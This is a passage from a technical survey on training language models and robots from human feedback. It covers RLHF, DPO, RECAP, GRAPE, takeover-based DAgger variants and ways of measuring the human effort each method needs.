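| β | Best probability for "switch it off" |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 27% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 93% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% |

With only two answers, the penalty is just a hindrance. But a real model can write practically unlimited answers, and the reward model has learned from a small sample of them, mostly written by the supervised model. The reward model's scores are less reliable for unusual text, so without the penalty, the policy may learn to write nonsense that scores highly. The penalty also stops the model from giving everyone the same answer.

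The training worked well enough that contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

### DPO: leaving out the reward model

The best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would require a sum over every possible answer, so the formula looks useless in practice. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward instead:

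r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy's own probabilities and the starting model's:

loss = −log σ(β × log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β × log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

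The person preferred y_w to y_l, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model to minimise this loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the formula predicts that raters will choose each answer half the time. Suppose 88% of them choose "switch it off". With β = 1, the average loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 65%, the same result as the longer route. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers the other's, and the change is larger when the model's implied rewards rank the two answers wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without that weighting.

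DPO matched or beat the standard reinforcement learning method in its creators' tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. It became popular because it is much simpler, but Lambert reports that reinforcement learning still tends to perform better when developers can afford it. Contrastive Preference Learning similarly replaces reinforcement learning in training a robot's actions.

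RLHF is now only one stage of training a language model. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model, and AI models now provide many of the labels that people used to provide.

### What changes when the answer is a movement

| | Language model | Robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | A single answer | Often hundreds of movements |
| Another attempt costs | A little computing | Robot time, wear, and someone to reset the scene |
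| Usual judge | Trained, paid raters | The user or a researcher |
| Comparisons | Often hundreds of thousands | Often tens or hundreds per task |
| A bad attempt costs | Little, if nobody acts on it | Perhaps a broken cup, or a broken arm |

InstructGPT's training treats an answer as one action. The model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score, and the episode ends. Nothing unexpected happens while it writes because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the next situation is just the old text plus whatever the model added. There is usually no discount factor. With a robot arm, however, a cup may slip, and a bad grip at the beginning may cause a spill near the end. The algorithm has to determine which movement was responsible. HIL-SERL does this with a critic that estimates the value of each step, and the regret model of preferences does it by taking into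 account what was still achievable after each clip.

*SARM* (2025) argues that learning from preferences works poorly on long tasks with several stages, and proposes a reward model that recognises stages and tracks progress frame by frame. Language models are starting to face similar problems now that they work as agents over many steps.

Language models can generate extra attempts cheaply, which affects how researchers choose what to label. A human judgement of text often costs much more than another answer, so *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) recommends generating a large pool of answers and paying people to compare only the most informative pairs. Extra attempts are harder to get on a physical robot. *Physical AI* (2026) lists slow interaction, costly resets, worn equipment, delayed rewards and safety risks as difficulties. Robot algorithms therefore reuse old attempts,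 as PEBBLE does when it rescores everything the agent has done, or search for good questions in a simulator.

Resets also affect the mathematics. In DPO, the normalizing term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. A language model can be given exactly the same prompt repeatedly, but a robot never starts from quite the same scene twice, even if someone carefully puts the cup back. Part of the difference between two attempts may therefore be due to chance differences in the starting scene.

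The judges also differ. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons of text a week. Each comparison took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. InstructGPT's rankings amount to between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, though those from a single ranking overlap heavily. Pairs of contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, but with so much data the reward model can average out a lot of disagreement. It learns the preferences of a group, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge was mostly their contractors and researchers.

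The coffee robot's owner is the right person to ask but won't answer 200,000 questions. Averaging in the neighbours' answers wouldn't help much if, unlike the owner, they don't mind coffee near their laptops. So robot researchers work hard to choose each question, and many of them limit the reward to a few features. A text reward model also works for every kind of request, whereas a new robot task often needs new labels.

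### Failures that nobody wants to collect

A reward model needs examples of bad behaviour to learn to recognise it. Bad text is plentiful, and a language model can produce more in seconds. But in *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out that robot failures take time to produce and can damage hardware, and that researchers who want clean demonstrations often throw the failures away.

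Three recent reward models that score videos of robots were tested against people's ratings of real attempts. For picking up and placing objects, the models ordered pairs of attempts as people did 72% to 77% of the time. For using tools, they did so 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one example, a robot with two arms had to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The robot hit the bowl, but all three models kept giving it high rewards because the lid was getting closer to the table.

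Showing people more bad behaviour would give the reward model examples it needs, but a robot arm shouldn't swing a knife at someone to collect feedback. A safety filter would prevent that, and would also remove those examples. *Asking Smarter Questions* avoids this problem by showing people the possible behaviours in a simulator.

The penalty for straying has counterparts in robotics, such as the "fence" that ReF-HIL puts around human actions. On a robot, staying close to movements people have made also lowers the risk of breaking something. But the penalty is only a term in a training objective, and *Physical AI* warns that penalties can't replace hard limits, collision detection and an emergency stop.

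### Why people correct robots but rank chatbots' answers

People could correct a chatbot by rewriting its answers, and the first, supervised stage of training does use human writing. But ranking answers is usually easier, and rewriting helps only if the person writes better than the model, which has become rare. Lambert reports that stronger models now supply better example answers than most human writers can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

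Almost anyone can move a cup around a laptop better than a half-trained robot arm can, and can show the arm how with a quick push. When people can't demonstrate what they want, as with a backflip or an exoskeleton's gait, robot researchers ask them to compare options instead, as is done when training language models.

Robots are also easier to correct partway through a task. A robot arm often moves slowly enough for its owner to grab it before it tips a cup, whereas a chatbot typically writes faster than anyone can read, so the rater sees a finished answer.

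A single mistake can also do more damage in a robot's task than in a language model's answer. An answer with one clumsy sentence may still be useful, but if a robot arm drops a cup at step 20 of 100, the other 80 steps are worthless. Comparing two attempts that both ended in a spill reveals little about how to avoid one. If a person takes control at step 19, the robot gets an example of the action it should have taken.

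Errors also compound when a language model generates text, because one bad token can lead to others. Lambert applies the bound that motivated DAgger, but only as an analogy, because language models predict probabilities instead of making simple right-or-wrong choices. Developers increasingly use on-policy distillation, a remedy that resembles DAgger. The model writes its own answer, and a stronger model supplies the probabilities it would have given at every token. This can mean labeling thousands of tokens per answer, which no person could do. Alibaba used a form of this method for Qwen3, and DeepSeek used one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

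So the two fields are closer than their names suggest. Kaufmann and colleagues count corrections, and even indirect signals, as feedback for RLHF. But their survey focuses on methods that don't need a person continuously present, which leaves out most learning from takeovers.

### Feedback, demonstrations or a hand-written reward?

| Method | What it needs from people | Where it tends to win |
| --- | --- | --- |
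| Hand-written reward | A formula for success | Success is easy to measure and practice is cheap |
| Pure imitation | Many good demonstrations | The robot meets familiar situations |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A few good demonstrations, and often a list of features | The goal stays the same but the scene changes |
| Comparisons | Judgements of finished attempts | People recognise good behaviour but can't produce it |
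| Corrections and takeovers | Attention during the attempt, and a better motion | The robot is mostly right already |

A hand-written reward takes no further human effort once it works. For example, a program that checks mathematical answers can score millions of attempts. But every reward formula so far for carrying coffee past a laptop has had a loophole.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer which reward function would make a sensible person act as demonstrated, whereas imitation copies the actions. A common version treats every possible path as an option in the Boltzmann choice formula from the previous section, where β measures how reliably the person chooses.

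Suppose the owner steers the arm along Path B, and the only alternatives are Path A (2 seconds over the laptop, 1 metre), Path C (4 seconds, 1 metre) and Path D (0 seconds, 3 metres). With β = 1, the owner would choose B with probability 0.68 if the laptop matters as much as distance, and 0.22 if it doesn't matter. A robot that started with a 50% probability that the laptop matters should now raise it to 75%. The owner's choice of B over A in a comparison raised it only to 68%.

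The demonstration is more informative than a single comparison because the person chose it over three alternatives instead of one. A real arm has too many possible paths to list, so algorithms approximate the sum over them. Learning a reward is worth the extra work if the laptop moves, because the arm can plan a new detour, while pure imitation might repeat the old one.

Demonstrations are the weak point, because the way people act may not be the way they want a robot to act. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

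The same paper compares inverse reinforcement learning with DemPref, which starts from demonstrations and adds comparisons. Fifteen people taught a Fetch robot to reach a goal while keeping its arm low and avoiding a block. They gave five demonstrations by keyboard for inverse reinforcement learning, and gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons for DemPref. The researchers trained a policy on each learned reward in simulation, then ran it on the real arm in a rearranged scene.

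People thought the robot trained with DemPref did the task better, and they preferred teaching with DemPref. The other robot often didn't move toward the goal. It had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which now stood closer to the arm.

Bıyık and colleagues chose the amounts so that a simulated learner would do about equally well with both methods, though, and didn't match the time or effort people spent. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, so participants waited more than 11 minutes for 15 questions, and they didn't rate DemPref as easier.

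In their simulations, a robot given one demonstration learned about as much from 10 comparisons as it otherwise did from 20 to 35. More demonstrations didn't always help. On the simulated Fetch arm, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, three gave worse results than one.

*Asking Smarter Questions* uses demonstrations more selectively. Someone teaching the coffee arm may keep the cup level but forget how close it passes to a person. The robot keeps what it learned about the features its teacher handled consistently, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and asks about those. In simulation, this improved the learned reward by an average of 13% after five questions, compared with standard question selection. In a study with 12 people, telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about also helped, though one "liked balancing the [features]" without such guidance.

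The paper also compares workload, using a standard questionnaire. Twelve people who answered comparisons on a screen reported much less physical demand than 12 others who had demonstrated by moving a robot arm by hand (3.8 against 31.7). Their overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but that difference could easily be chance, and it almost disappeared when physical demand was left out. Comparisons may therefore take less physical effort than demonstrations, but not much less mental effort.

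The cable task in the Res-HIL experiments may be the fairest test so far of how best to use human time in robotics. A few demonstrations followed by supervised practice worked better than demonstrations alone, in nearly the same total time. But this was one task in one laboratory, and an hour of watching a robot may be less tiring than an hour of steering it.

Language-model researchers can make cleaner comparisons because their labels have prices. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI-generated preference data at the same dollar budget instead of the same number of examples. To do the same for robots, researchers would have to price an operator's hour, an owner's attention and the robot's time.

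## How is feedback used to improve large robot models?

Most of the robots described so far learned one task with a small network. A VLA such as π0.7 starts with far more knowledge. Engineers make one by training a vision-language model on demonstrations from many robots until it can output movements. Physical Intelligence built an earlier model, π0.6, from a vision-language model with four billion parameters and an "action expert" with 860 million. π0.6 produces a *chunk* of 50 actions for the next second. The robot carries out the first part, and then the model produces a new chunk.

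These models learn from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, yet they are often slow and unreliable. According to Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a company blog post, it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half the time by imitation, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. One reason is that errors compound. The robots are slow partly because a policy that copies people has no way of becoming faster than they are, and it may also hesitate where they didn't. In *RL Token* (2026), Xu, Springenberg and colleagues found that a VLA plugging in a network cable often approached the socket, backed off, adjusted and tried again.

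### Why standard reinforcement learning fits badly

Practice should help with both problems. The most common way to learn from practice is to use a policy-gradient method, such as COACH or the algorithm that trained InstructGPT. These methods raise the probability of actions that turned out well, which requires calculating the probability the policy gave to each action. A language model calculates this for every token it writes. Some VLAs do too, because they represent each movement as one of a fixed set of sizes and treat each size as a token.

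π0.6 and many other recent VLAs use *flow matching* instead. The model starts with random numbers and nudges them, over several steps, towards a realistic movement. Different random starts can lead to different movements, so the same model can take the cup round the laptop on the left or on the right, without averaging the two into a path over the keyboard. But it never calculates how probable a movement was. Working that out means tracing how the whole process stretches and squeezes the space of random starts, which is too slow for routine training. Researchers can use approximations, but there is a second difficulty. Policy-gradient methods usually want fresh attempts after every few updates, and a physical robot can't supply them that fast.

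### RECAP: imitate everything, with a label

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) turns reinforcement learning into imitation. Its method, RECAP, trains the vision-language-action model (VLA) to copy everything in its data, with a written label marking each example as good or bad. When the robot is put to work, the model is always given the "good" label.

To produce the labels, a person first marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt, and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. At any point in a successful attempt, the total future reward is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. A second network, the value model, learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction.

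A prediction of −100 can mean that the robot is about 100 steps from finishing. If the penalty for failure is 1,000, it can also mean that the robot is 20 steps from the end with an 8% risk of failing. So one number covers both speed and reliability, and the size of the penalty determines how much speed to give up for a safer attempt.

The advantage of a stretch of actions is

advantage = reward during the stretch + value afterwards − value before

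Suppose the coffee arm's value is −100 and it carries out ten steps, which earn −10.

| Value after ten steps | Advantage | What may have happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −80 | −10 − 80 + 100 = +10 | A good grip saved ten steps |
| −90 | −10 − 90 + 100 = 0 | The arm progressed as expected |
| −105 | −10 − 105 + 100 = −15 | The cup slipped, which cost 15 steps |

When RECAP learns from practice, it looks 50 steps ahead instead of ten. This lets it identify the action that caused a problem, even when the problem appears late. For example, a robot making espresso may pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at a bad angle and struggle much later to fit it into the machine. If the value model has been trained on enough attempts that went badly after such a grip, the value it predicts drops when the robot makes the grip.

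Each chunk of actions then gets the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input. Amin and colleagues set the dividing line by how much of the robot's practice should count as positive, usually about 40%, rather than putting it at zero. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they allowed only about 10%. With a dividing line at +12, even the good grip in the table would count as negative.

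To see why this improves the policy, suppose the arm grips the cup by the rim 80% of the time and by the handle 20%, and that 25% of rim grips and 75% of handle grips get a positive label. Out of 100 grips, 20 are positive rim grips and 15 are positive handle grips. A policy that has learned what positive grips look like will therefore choose the handle 15 times out of 35, or 43% of the time, instead of 20%.

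The general formula is

new probability ∝ old probability × (probability given "positive" / old probability)^β

With β = 1, the handle's share is 43%, and with β = 2 it is 69%. In theory, the new policy can't be worse than the one that collected the data if the advantages are right. Larger values of β can produce overly aggressive movements, so Amin and colleagues mostly leave β at 1 and adjust the dividing line. They also hide the label in 30% of the training examples, because using the formula with a larger β requires a model that also works without the label.

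The algorithm never needs the probability of a movement. Flow matching training works as usual, with one more phrase in the model's input. Freeform Preference Learning used the same approach, but with several human-labelled qualities instead of a single advantage.

### Why a takeover always counts as good

In each round of RECAP, the current policy attempts the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert operator who takes over when it makes a mistake. The value model and the VLA then train on all the data collected so far. Both restart from their original pretrained versions each round so that errors don't build up.

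RECAP labels the operator's actions "positive" whatever the value model predicts. This follows DAgger and is a sensible default, because the value model's predictions may be unreliable for a recovery the robot has never performed.

In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can't guarantee the best possible action and that taking over interrupts the robot's motion. A slow, clumsy takeover also gets the same label as a quick one. They therefore use takeovers to fix large mistakes and show the robot movements it wouldn't have found, and leave details such as speed for the robot to improve through practice. They suggest that future work could use the value model to label takeovers as well. The value model may also overrate the mistakes that led to a takeover, as HIL-SERL's critic did.

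*BEE* (2026) proposes using corrections more selectively. A network learns how a person would correct the VLA's proposed action, and how consistent those corrections are in each direction of movement. If operators always lift the cup by about 5 cm but shift it sideways by anything from 0 to 10 cm, the policy has to keep its lift close to 5 cm but can try different sideways movements to find the best one.

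### What practice achieved

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot. They compared the final policies with the same pretrained model after training on demonstrations of each task. Throughput, the number of successes per hour, rises when the robot fails less or works faster.

| Task and time limit | Practice | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no takeovers | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
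| Varied laundry, 500 seconds | 450 attempts alone, 287 with takeovers | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 attempts alone, 429 with takeovers | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Folding, labelling and stacking a box, 600 seconds | Two rounds, each with 600 attempts alone and 360 with takeovers | Throughput fell at first, then doubled in the second round |

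The success rate was above roughly 90% on every task except the varied laundry, where the test used a button-up shirt, one of the hardest items. Most failures with the boxes happened because the robot ran out of time.

The final policies had learned from hundreds of extra attempts, and any method might have improved with that much data. To check this, Amin and colleagues gave the same data from the T-shirts and shorts task to a policy-gradient method and to a method that imitates actions more strongly the higher their advantage. Neither improved much on the version trained on demonstrations. The policy-gradient method was stable only when each update was very small, and the other method produced slow policies. This is good evidence that the labels matter, at least for that task.

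In another experiment, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up. The researchers laid the shirt out in a way that often made the earlier policy fold it wrongly. After two rounds of practice, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The paper says that it learned this without takeovers, but the appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 attempts with corrections for this experiment and about 1,000 without, so it is unclear whether success labels alone were enough.

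The company also ran the policies for long periods. One made espresso drinks for 13 hours, another folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and a third assembled 59 boxes in a chocolate factory. π0.7, a single general model, later performed as well as these specialized policies.

RECAP still needs people to judge the attempts, reset the scene and take over from the robot. It also explores very little. If the arm never happens to grip the cup by the handle, and no operator shows it how, there will be no handle grip to label "positive".

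### Ranking whole attempts

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adapted DPO to VLAs by applying its formula to pairs of complete robot attempts. It used OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter VLA that outputs actions as tokens and therefore gives each one a probability.

The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so small changes compound. If training makes each of 100 actions in the better attempt 1% more probable, the whole attempt becomes 2.7 times as probable. If the worse attempt's probability is unchanged and DPO's β is 1, the probability the formula gives the correct ranking rises from 50% to 73%.

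Zhang and colleagues automated the ranking of the robot's attempts because they considered human ranking too slow. Vision models split the task into stages and find key points in the scene, such as the cup and an obstacle. A language model then writes a cost function for each stage. An attempt's final score combines these costs, whether it succeeded, and the probability the policy assigned to it. The algorithm pairs each of the best attempts with each of the worst, so the top five and bottom five give 25 pairs. It trains the policy on these pairs, collects new attempts and repeats.

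In 300 trials per method across 30 tasks on a physical arm, GRAPE succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 32.3% for imitation alone and 39.3% for a version of DPO that compares single steps. The detailed ranking seems to matter, because GRAPE's average success rate in simulation fell from 43% to 35% when the researchers instead paired random successes with random failures.

Changing the cost functions also changes what the robot learns to prefer. On the physical arm, a version that put more weight on avoiding collisions reduced the collision rate from 53% to 30%. A version aimed at completing the task collided more often (39%) but also succeeded slightly more often (58% against 54%). These trade-offs are useful, but a language model's code, rather than a person's judgement, determined which attempts were better.

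### Getting preferences from takeovers

GRAPE needs two attempts from the same starting point, which is hard to arrange on a real desk. Comparing single actions is even harder, because a robot that has knocked over a cup can't go back and try a different action.

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, avoid pairs altogether. Their algorithm marks the ten steps before each takeover as undesirable and everything else as desirable, including the person's corrections. Training then tries to increase these quantities:

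for a desirable action: λ × σ(log(π / π_ref) − z)

for an undesirable action: λ × σ(z − log(π / π_ref))

Here π is the action's probability under the current policy, π_ref is its probability before this round of training, and σ is the S-shaped function from DPO. z measures how far the whole policy has drifted, and λ is a weight. With z = 0 and λ = 1, raising a good action's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the first quantity from 0.5 to 0.6, and lowering a bad action's probability from 0.2 to 0.1 increases the second from 0.5 to 0.67.

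The weights take into account the distance between movements, which comparing tokens alone would miss. If the right movement is 20 mm, 21 mm is almost perfect and 80 mm could be dangerous, but both are simply wrong tokens. Xia and colleagues therefore convert the tokens back into movements and measure how far apart they are. A good action gets more weight when the policy's movement is still far from it, and a bad action gets more weight when the policy's movement is still close.

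They tested this on four simulated tasks, with 50 supervised attempts per task. They also tested it on a physical arm that had to fit a square piece onto a stick, with 20 supervised attempts. They then tested the arm 20 times in the original scene and 20 times in each of three scenes where the stick's position, the tablecloth or the stick's colour had changed.

| Method | Simulation, average success (%) | Physical arm, successes out of 80 |
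| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the supervised attempts | 40.5 | 25 |
| Imitating the new data (DAgger) | 39 | 22 |
| GRAPE's formula | 41.5 | 36 |
| Xia and colleagues' method | 48 | 45 |

In the original scene alone, the method raised the arm's successes from 13 to 17 out of 20, which could be luck, but the total over all four scenes is more convincing. In simulation, ordinary DPO did worst, at 37%. Its bad examples were the policy's own actions with random noise added, so it never learned from a real mistake. Leaving out the distance weights gave about 44%.

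Plain imitation of the takeovers didn't help. Xia and colleagues think that the new data differed too much from the demonstrations and that nothing kept the model from losing skills it had already learned. In a related test, they trained models on altered versions of three simulated tasks and then tested them on the originals. Average success there fell from 39% to 31% with imitation but rose to 45% with their method.

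Marking exactly ten steps is crude because it will include some harmless actions and miss a bad grip that caused trouble much later. This is why PACT searches for the point where progress stopped. Xia and colleagues have also tested their method only on models that output tokens, so it doesn't solve the problem of flow matching.

Recent work relies even less on human judgement. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that describe their next step before taking it. A separate network scores how well each description matches the movement, and the best and worst matches become a preference pair for training. The resulting movements were about as good as those from full supervised training, with less need for people to annotate each step.

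In *From Reasoning to Action*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a way to use a policy-gradient method with flow matching. They freeze the VLA and train a small network to choose its random starting numbers. The network draws these numbers from a bell curve, whose probabilities are easy to calculate. The reward is also automatic, and depends on whether the movement matches the robot's written plan and is expected to end in the right place.

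### What does each kind of feedback add?

A success label provides only one bit of information about an attempt that may last several minutes. It is still very useful in RECAP because the value model uses it to evaluate every step and the reward favours finishing sooner. This is how the robot learned to fold T-shirts faster without anyone touching the controls. However, labels help little if a robot never succeeds.

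Takeovers can get such a robot started, since they show it actions it wouldn't have tried. They become less useful as it improves. Amin and colleagues used none for the T-shirts because operators found it hard to correct a policy that was nearly as fast as they were. The team generally got the best results by combining takeovers with the robot's own attempts, although which helped more depended on the task.

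Comparisons could show how one success differs from another, which the other two leave out. Under RECAP's reward, the faster of two successful coffee deliveries is always better, even if the cup passed closer to the laptop. The person labelling the attempts can call the closer one a failure, as the researchers did with the upside-down collar, but the label can only be pass or fail. GRAPE shows that a VLA can learn finer trade-offs from rankings. None of these preference methods used comparisons made by people, so it is still unclear how much better, or less consistent, human rankings would be.

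### Practising only the hard part

RECAP retrains the entire VLA between rounds, which took an average of about 200 hours on an H100 graphics processor. Xu and colleagues, also at Physical Intelligence, wanted a robot to improve within hours, while it practices. They freeze the VLA and train two small networks beside it, a policy and a critic.

The small networks need a compact description of the scene. The researchers first collect 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations of the task, then use them to fine-tune the VLA and to train an encoder. The encoder compresses the VLA's internal representation into one short list of numbers, called the *RL token*. A second network has to rebuild the original representation from this list, so the encoder must keep the information that matters.

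During practice, the VLA proposes a movement, and the small policy revises it. Training minimises

−(critic's value of the revised movement) + β × (distance from the VLA's proposal)²

Suppose the VLA proposes moving a plug 10 mm, and the critic's value for a movement of *a* mm is −(*a* − 14)², which is highest at 14 mm. With β = 1, the policy moves the plug 12 mm, and with β = 3, it moves it 11 mm. Without the penalty, it would move the plug the full 14 mm, which is risky early on, when the critic's estimates are still unreliable. In tests with the network cable, removing the penalty hurt performance more than any other change.

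The policy could also learn to just copy the proposal. To prevent this, the researchers hide the proposal from the policy in some training examples, so it has to learn to produce a movement by itself.

People decide when the VLA should hand over to the small policy, mark each attempt as a success or failure, and can take control themselves if they want to. When they do, their actions replace the VLA's proposal in the stored data, so the penalty then trains the small policy to act more like the person. Afterwards, the VLA can learn from the recorded handovers when to hand over to the small policy.

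The hard part of each task lasts 5 to 20 seconds, or 250 to 1,000 commands. The small policy chooses ten actions at a time, so training has to propagate the final reward back through only 25 to 100 decisions. HIL-SERL, which chooses one action at a time, failed to learn to plug in the network cable from the same amount of data. Unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the failure, since two of the researchers, Xu and Levine, had helped develop it.

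The robot practised for 15 minutes to 5 hours per task, not counting resets and other delays. On a difficult task with an electric screwdriver, success rose from 20% to 65%. The robot also became up to three times as fast on the hardest part of a task. The VLA was already reliable at inserting the network cable, and training it to imitate takeovers kept it reliable but made it only a little faster. After practice with the RL token, half of the robot's attempts at the insertion were faster than every human demonstration. When the plug caught on the edge of the socket, the robot kept pressing and wiggled it in, which no operator had shown it.

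## How much human work does feedback save?

Researchers measure human work in several ways, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes of control | Time spent steering | Time spent watching |
| Takeovers | How often the person steps in | How long each takeover lasts |
| Questions | Comparisons or scores given | Time spent viewing and thinking |
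| Switches of attention | How often the person must drop another job | The work done after each switch |
| Robots per person | How many robots one person looks after | How long robots wait for help |

Suppose the coffee arm practises for an hour a day. On the first day, its owner takes over 30 times for 10 seconds each. A week later, the owner takes over 3 times, so the time spent steering has fallen from 5 minutes to 30 seconds. But if the owner has to watch the whole session to know when to take over, they still spend an hour on it. HIL-SERL's operators eventually stopped taking over, but the method still relies on someone watching the robot practise.

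Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, count the cost of switching as well as steering:

burden = number of takeovers × (time lost in switching + time steering per takeover)

If each switch takes 10 seconds, six takeovers of 2 seconds add up to 72 seconds, while two takeovers of 15 seconds add up to 50. The person who takes over twice steers for longer but spends less time overall. This calculation leaves out time spent watching the robot, so it gives the person's total time only if the robot calls them when it needs help.

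### Robots that ask for help

A robot that uses ThriftyDAgger asks for help when it is in an unfamiliar situation or likely to fail. It judges familiarity by how much several policies disagree, which is similar to how HG-DAgger measures doubt. A separate network estimates the chance of reaching the goal. The robot needs both tests because a familiar situation, such as moving a fork towards someone's mouth, can still be risky.

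The person sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the algorithm sets each threshold so that only that share of the situations the robot has visited would exceed it. The rule for handing control back is stricter, which makes takeovers longer but less frequent.

Hoque and colleagues compared this with HG-DAgger and two earlier methods in which the robot asks for help. A simulated arm had to put a ring over a peg, and the counts come from successful attempts during training.

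| Method | Who decides | Takeovers per attempt | Human actions per attempt | Later success without help (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.9 | 20 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.5 | 13 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.5 | 20 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.9 | 44 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger had the fewest takeovers and the best final policy, but the person steered for more than twice as many steps as with HG-DAgger. By the burden formula, it saves time over HG-DAgger only if each switch takes longer than about 38 steps. This comparison leaves out the time the person must spend watching the robot with HG-DAgger.

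In a second experiment, ten people each supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them. They found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger and 21 with LazyDAgger, the next best method. The robots completed 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with LazyDAgger. With HG-DAgger, people had to watch all three robots and couldn't play, but the robots completed only 5.1 tasks.

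A robot can also learn which requests are worth making. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on records of how useful past help had been. They report fewer unnecessary alerts and better support for novices, with no loss of performance for experts.

### One team, many robots

A person who doesn't have to watch one robot can help several. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how a small team should divide its time among a large fleet that shares one policy, so that every takeover provides training data for all the robots. They propose this measure:

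return on human effort = (people / robots) × tasks completed / (1 + time spent helping)

Suppose one person looks after ten coffee arms, which make 200 deliveries with 19 minutes of help. The return is 1/10 × 200/(19 + 1) = 1. If a better policy makes the same deliveries with 9 minutes of help, the return doubles to 2.

The algorithm ranks the robots and sends available helpers to those at the top. Stuck robots normally come first because they can't do anything until someone resets them, followed by uncertain robots and then robots that are likely to get stuck. Early in training, however, the algorithm leaves stuck robots idle, because their policy is still poor and they would soon get stuck again. The helpers spend that time teaching instead.

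With 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, this ranking completed more tasks than the alternatives in all three test environments, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. But the supervisors were trained policies that could switch robots instantly. When two people supervised four real arms pushing blocks, the advantage was small. Hoque and colleagues think this is partly because people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which leaves the robot uncertain in situations where it doesn't need help.

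*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the load on one operator from measurements of a single robot. In the most demanding of four tasks, a person took over for 42 seconds during 1,365 seconds of practice. Ten such robots would need 31% of the operator's time, and ten robots on the least demanding task would need 8.5%. These averages don't show how often robots would need help at the same time. If each robot needed help independently of the others, two or more would need it at once about 4% of the time on the most demanding task. The estimate also leaves out the time the operator spends watching the robots, and nobody tested it with ten robots.

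Takeovers are only part of a fleet operator's work. In *HELP* (2026), a system for training many physical robots at once, one floor operator handles both takeovers and resets for several robots.

### Stepping in before the mistake

An operator who sees only the robot's current movement often corrects it after something has gone wrong. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang et al., November 2026) presents PHIL, which shows the operator the policy's planned path for the next second and a half. A headset overlays the path on the real workspace and updates it every half second. If the path leads to a mistake, the operator takes over before the robot gets there.

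The policy keeps proposing paths during the takeover, and the operator hands control back when one looks acceptable. Each rejected proposal and the movement that replaced it form a comparison for training.

The researchers tested PHIL on four physical tasks, including folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. Each method learned from five attempts with corrections. When the policy had learned only from demonstrations of the task before the corrections, PHIL's average success rate was 70%, against 44% for HG-DAgger. With a pretrained VLA, the rates were 77% and 58%.

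Unlike HG-DAgger, PHIL collects corrections early and also learns from comparisons. The researchers separated the effects of these two differences using the smallest sets of demonstrations. The table shows average success over the four tasks, with 25 attempts per task.

| When the operator stepped in | Imitating the corrections (%) | Learning from comparisons (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without a preview | 37 | 31 |
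| Three attempts without a preview, two with | 52 | 12 |
| With a preview | 40 | 54 |
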